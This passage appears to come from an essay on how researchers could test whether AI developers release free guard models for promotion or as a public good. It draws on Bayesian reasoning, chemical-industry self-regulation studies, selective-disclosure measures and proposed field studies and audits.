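Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) tell political scientists in *Understanding Bayesianism* that a fact supports one explanation over another only to the extent that the first makes the fact more likely than the second does. If both make it equally likely, the fact doesn't help to choose between them, however well it fits either one.

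To apply the rule, we can treat the readings for now as rival accounts of the developer's main reason for paying for a tool, either to protect others or to promote itself. Someone who considers the two equally likely starts with even odds, then multiplies them by each new fact's probability on one account divided by its probability on the other. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Fact | Probability if the main reason is to protect others | Probability if the main reason is promotion | New odds in favour of protection |
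|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chose a permissive licence | 80% | 70% | 8 to 7, or 53% |
| It still maintains the tool long after it stopped selling the matching model | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1, or 86% |

The licence barely changes the odds, but long upkeep is strong evidence against promotion. Abandoning the tool would be weaker evidence for promotion, because even a well-meaning developer can run out of money. On the same figures, the chance of abandonment is 90% if the tool is promotion and 40% if it isn't, so the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of promotion.

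Six independent pieces of evidence as weak as the licence would together bring the odds to about 2.2 to 1. But facts about a launch are rarely independent, because the same few people may choose the licence, the date and the wording of the announcement.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, admit that researchers cannot fix probabilities like these unambiguously, but argue that writing them down shows where people disagree. A critic might think that a company seeking a good reputation has a 30% chance of maintaining an old tool, rather than 10%. The same upkeep then gives odds of only 2 to 1. The critic and the defender can then look at how long companies have maintained their other free tools instead of arguing about generosity in general.

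### Both readings can be true

The calculation treated the readings as rivals, but a tool can promote its maker and protect a shop at the same time. Bennett and colleagues discuss a similar problem in research on rebellions, where some scholars blame greed and others blame grievance. They consider "both matter" too vague to test unless a researcher spells out how the two causes work together. For example, greedy leaders might be able to start a rebellion only where many people already have a grievance.

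A developer might pay for a free safety tool only because it helps sell a language model, or it might pay even without those sales. Small companies benefit either way while the model is selling, so the two motives can be told apart only by whether the developer keeps paying for the tool after the model stops selling.

Developers are accused of using free safety tools to promote their models, resist regulation and exaggerate safety. These three claims also need separate tests, and testing them would not show whether a tool protects smaller deployers. A developer could use a guard model to win customers and lobby against regulation, and the model could still stop a chatbot from giving a child dangerous advice.

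The table lists tests for all of these. The public-good reading concerns only what a tool does for others, so it implies little about lobbying or control. For the rows on those two topics, the table uses a stronger version in which the developer also intends to protect others.

| Test | Promotion reading predicts | Public-good reading predicts | Source of data | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
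| Support for rivals' models | The tool works best with the developer's own models, and problems with rivals' models wait longer for a fix | It works equally well with all of them | Documentation, bug reports, tests with several chatbots | Mostly, but someone would have to compare repair times |
| Upkeep after commercial interest ends | Updates soon stop | Updates continue, or the developer pays someone else to make them | Release histories, budgets | Release dates are public and budgets are not; most tools are too young |
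| Outside control | The developer keeps the important decisions | It lets others make them and helps with the cost | Governance rules, records of code changes, funding agreements | Largely for software, rarely for funding |
| Publication of failures | The developer reports flattering averages | It reports recall and false alarms for each harm, including bad results | Developers' reports, independent tests | For some tools |
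| Citation in lobbying | The developer cites the tool against rules, even rules about other harms | It cites the tool only where relevant, whether or not it likes the rule | Policy submissions, testimony, letters | Many documents are public, but private meetings leave few records |
| Support for binding rules | The developer opposes rules that would cost it money, or supports those that hurt rivals more | It supports rules that also bind its own products | The same documents, and its positions on particular bills | Partly |
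| Measured benefit to smaller deployers | No clear prediction, since a useful tool is also good promotion | Harm falls further than it would with the alternatives | Labelled conversations from platforms | Hardly at all |

Two of these tests can give conflicting results. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) studied what happened when Meta handed control of PyTorch, its software for building AI, to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. PyTorch was already free to use and modify, so the main change was who controlled it. Using records of 4,138 contributors, they found that participation by other companies rose by about 25%, while Meta's rose briefly and then fell sharply.

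A developer that gives up control may therefore also do less of the upkeep, and anyone who looked only at the developer's own contributions would mistake the handover for neglect. In PyTorch's case, the extra help came from chip makers, who needed the software to work with their products. Companies that only used PyTorch contributed no more than before. Smaller deployers resemble those users, so the result fits Olson's argument about leaving the work to others.

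### Why launch language, downloads and timing say little

Almost any company would describe its free tool as a help to developers, whatever its reasons for releasing it, so what a company says at launch is more informative when it works against the company's interests. OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on enough good examples can outperform its guard model. That admission is better evidence of its motives than a slogan about level playing fields, because a company interested only in promotion would be more tempted to leave it out.

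Download counts have the same problem, since a successful advertisement and a successful public service would both attract many downloads. The counts would be more useful if they showed how many downloads came from small companies that had no protection before, or from companies that later bought the developer's language model.

A release that coincides with a political event is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because lawmakers are nearly always doing something about AI. If 40 weeks of the year contained a relevant vote, hearing or consultation, a company that picked its release dates at random would hit one of those weeks 77% of the time, while a company that timed every release for political effect would always hit one. A single coincidence would therefore raise the odds that a company times its releases politically from even to only 1.3 to 1. Repeated releases just before decisions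 about the harms the tools address would be stronger evidence, as would an internal message explaining the date.

### What the chemical industry's records could show

Industries with longer records offer better methods. For example, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme. The programme set out more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The industry association had never expelled a member for falling short.

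King and Lenox used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. Because the chemicals ranged from phosgene, a chemical weapon, to food colouring, they weighted each one by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's releases from its size and line of business. A factory that released more than predicted got a bad score.

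Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, so King and Lenox warned against concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve.

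Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care probably didn't cause that fall. The comparison isn't perfect. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which would have made non-members improve faster.

The programme later changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits the research with directly helping the programme improve. He adds that effective programmes usually face pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, and that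 the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. American law made factories report their toxic releases, but no law makes a shop count its chatbot's harmful replies. Members of Responsible Care also promised to clean up their own factories, while a developer that publishes a guard model offers to help with other companies' chatbots. A study of guard models should therefore compare deployers that use them with deployers that don't, rather than one developer with another.

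### How to measure selective disclosure

A company can mislead by reporting its good results and leaving out the bad ones, even if every number it publishes is true. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this in the environmental reports of 4,750 companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They took the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company disclosed and subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators covered.

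An earlier version by Marquis and Toffel illustrates the measure with a railway company that produces 27 pollutants and reports 22 of them, so it appears to disclose 81%. But if those 22 pollutants cause only 51% of the company's environmental damage, its score for selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A score above zero means the company mostly reported its less harmful pollution.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective about what they disclosed, especially in countries with more environmental groups per person or stronger civil liberties. Marquis and colleagues think these companies expected outsiders to check their claims. If the same is true of AI, a little-known developer may present its guard model more favorably than OpenAI or Meta present theirs, which many researchers test.

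The measure would transfer fairly easily to guard models. For example, a developer might publish recall for eight of a guard model's ten categories of harm. If those eight account for 40% of the harmful messages the model misses, the score is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Independent testers could calculate the score from a shared set of labelled messages.

It has two weaknesses, though. A company that reports nothing gets a score of zero, the same as one that reports everything, so researchers would have to treat silent developers separately. The study also relied on estimates of how much damage each pollutant does, but there are no agreed figures for how many missed insults are as bad as one missed message about suicide.

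Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, come closer to testing for outright exaggeration. They compared the greenhouse gas reductions that companies reported to a voluntary American registry with the companies' actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell among companies that stayed out of the registry. Someone could do the same for safety tools by listing every claim a developer makes at launch and checking each against independent tests. That is easier for a claim like "catches 90% of threats" than for "helps developers build responsibly", which no test can refute.

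### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

Meta cited its voluntary commitments to the White House when it launched Purple Llama. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed these commitments on whether they had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find faults in its AI systems. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

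The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Companies that made no audio or image models also earned points for watermarking such content, because the questions didn't apply to them. Meta's partnerships with two child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the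 detection of some abuse.

Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group. They did not score companies that had refused to sign, so the results can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. None of the 30 questions is about whether a free tool protected the people who installed it. The study is still a useful model for checking vague promises. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, which shows that even careful readers disagree about such promises.

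### Study one: do guard models reduce harm?

The most useful missing evidence would show whether small platforms become safer when they install a guard model. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't settle this, because platforms often look for protection after a bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the model. Similarly, King and Lenox found that the factories with the worst scores in one year tended to improve fastest in the next.

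A better study would recruit perhaps 40 small platforms that want a guard model but can wait for it. A nonprofit such as ROOST could help half of them install one now and the other half six months later, drawing lots to decide the order. Each month, reviewers who don't know which platforms have the guard model would label a random sample of what users saw. The study shouldn't rely on the number of flags from the guard model itself, because that number also falls when the model goes out of date.

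These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Share of chatbot replies that were harmful | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms that installed the guard model | 1.0% | 0.6% | −0.4 points |
| Platforms still waiting | 1.0% | 0.9% | −0.1 points |
| Difference due to the guard model | | | −0.3 points |

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* used it to study a rule that made large American power plants report their greenhouse gases, and found that plants under the rule cut their emission rates by 7%. It also found that some owners behaved strategically. A platform might likewise clean up only the conversations it expects reviewers to read, so the sample should come from the whole service.

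The main expense would be labelling, because harmful replies are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table, by the usual statistical standard, reviewers would need to label about 30,000 replies for each of the four percentages, or 120,000 in total. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 1,000 hours. The actual figure would be higher because replies from the same platform tend to resemble each other. A foundation or a large developer could still afford it. Protecting the privacy of people's conversations may be harder than paying the reviewers.

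The public-good reading would gain strong support if harm fell much further at the platforms with the guard model than at those still waiting for it, without a large rise in blocked customers. The waiting platforms should keep their existing protection, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, so that the result measures what the new tool adds. If some platforms received WildGuard instead, the study could also show whether the large developer's tool was better than a nonprofit's. No improvement at all from the large developer's tool would count heavily against the public-good reading of it, and would also support the charge of exaggeration if the developer had promised an improvement.

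Researchers could use the same platforms to help test the promotion reading by recording which company's language model each one pays for. If platforms that received Meta's guard model moved to Meta's language models more often than those still waiting, the tool would be working as promotion, and it might also be reducing harm.

Researchers could run a cheaper but rougher version of this study when Google's Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Every remaining user will lose the tool on the same day, regardless of how their own platform is doing. Jigsaw also planned to stop accepting new users after February, so there should be few last-minute adopters. Researchers could compare these platforms with similar ones that never used Perspective, but they would have to start collecting samples this month.

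Many users have already prepared for the closure, which makes its effects harder to interpret. On Discourse's support forum, one person suggested switching to general language models, while another had written earlier that Perspective was their only toxicity tool. If harm stays level in January, Perspective may have been useless, or its users may have found a good replacement. To tell which, researchers would need to ask each platform what it switched to.

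### Study two: what do companies tell lawmakers?

Researchers could test the claim about regulation in a second study by reading every public submission on AI rules that about ten large developers made from 2023 to 2026, including letters on state bills and answers to government consultations. This would avoid the bias of picking out only the most embarrassing ones. The researchers would also read submissions from AI companies that release no safety tools, to see what companies say when they have no tool to mention.

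Two people would read each document separately and answer the same questions:

- Does the company support the binding rule, oppose it or ask for changes?
- Does it mention a free safety tool?
- Does it use the tool as a reason to weaken or drop the rule?
- Does the tool address the harm that the rule is meant to prevent?

Ideally, the readers would see the documents with company names removed, though they'd often guess the author.

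Raw agreement between the readers can mislead. If only 10% of submissions use a tool as an argument, two people who each assigned that label at random to 10% of the documents would agree 82% of the time, mostly on documents without such an argument. Agreement of 91% would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers should report a figure that corrects for chance.

The promotion reading would be more plausible if companies mentioned their tools mainly when opposing rules, especially rules the tools had little to do with. It would be more plausible still if a company's opposition hardened after it released a tool while other companies' opposition did not. The public-good reading would be more plausible if companies cited relevant tools just as often when supporting a rule, or told lawmakers that free tools make a requirement affordable for small businesses. If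 companies hardly mentioned the tools at all, the claim about regulation would look weak, whatever their other motives.

Even a perfect sample would miss conversations like Jensen Huang's meetings with President Trump and some of the lobbying trade associations do for their members. The study could show how companies argue in public but not why officials changed a rule.

### What only developers and auditors can supply

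Developers hold some of the most telling evidence. Only the developer knows how much it spends on upkeep, which failures it found before release and left out of its report, and whether users of its guard model went on to buy its language model. Its planning documents might also show what the people who approved the release hoped to gain. Deployers have the conversations that the first study needs, but they can't answer these questions.

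In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information is not enough to check leading developers' safety claims. They want independent auditors to interview staff and see confidential material, such as internal records and how a company divides its computing power. The auditors would then publish their conclusions without revealing that material. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two infeasible for now.

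An auditor with this kind of access could check whether a developer's internal tests match its published scores. Motives would be harder to check, because the proposal covers safety and security rather than marketing, and few companies would volunteer their sales plans. Court cases sometimes reveal such documents, but only by accident and usually years later.

Developers could provide some good evidence without an audit. For example, a developer releasing a guard model could promise to maintain the model for five years and to publish its recall and false alarm rates for every category twice a year. A company that mainly wanted publicity for a launch would be reluctant to make that promise and more reluctant to keep it. The promise would also help the shop plan.
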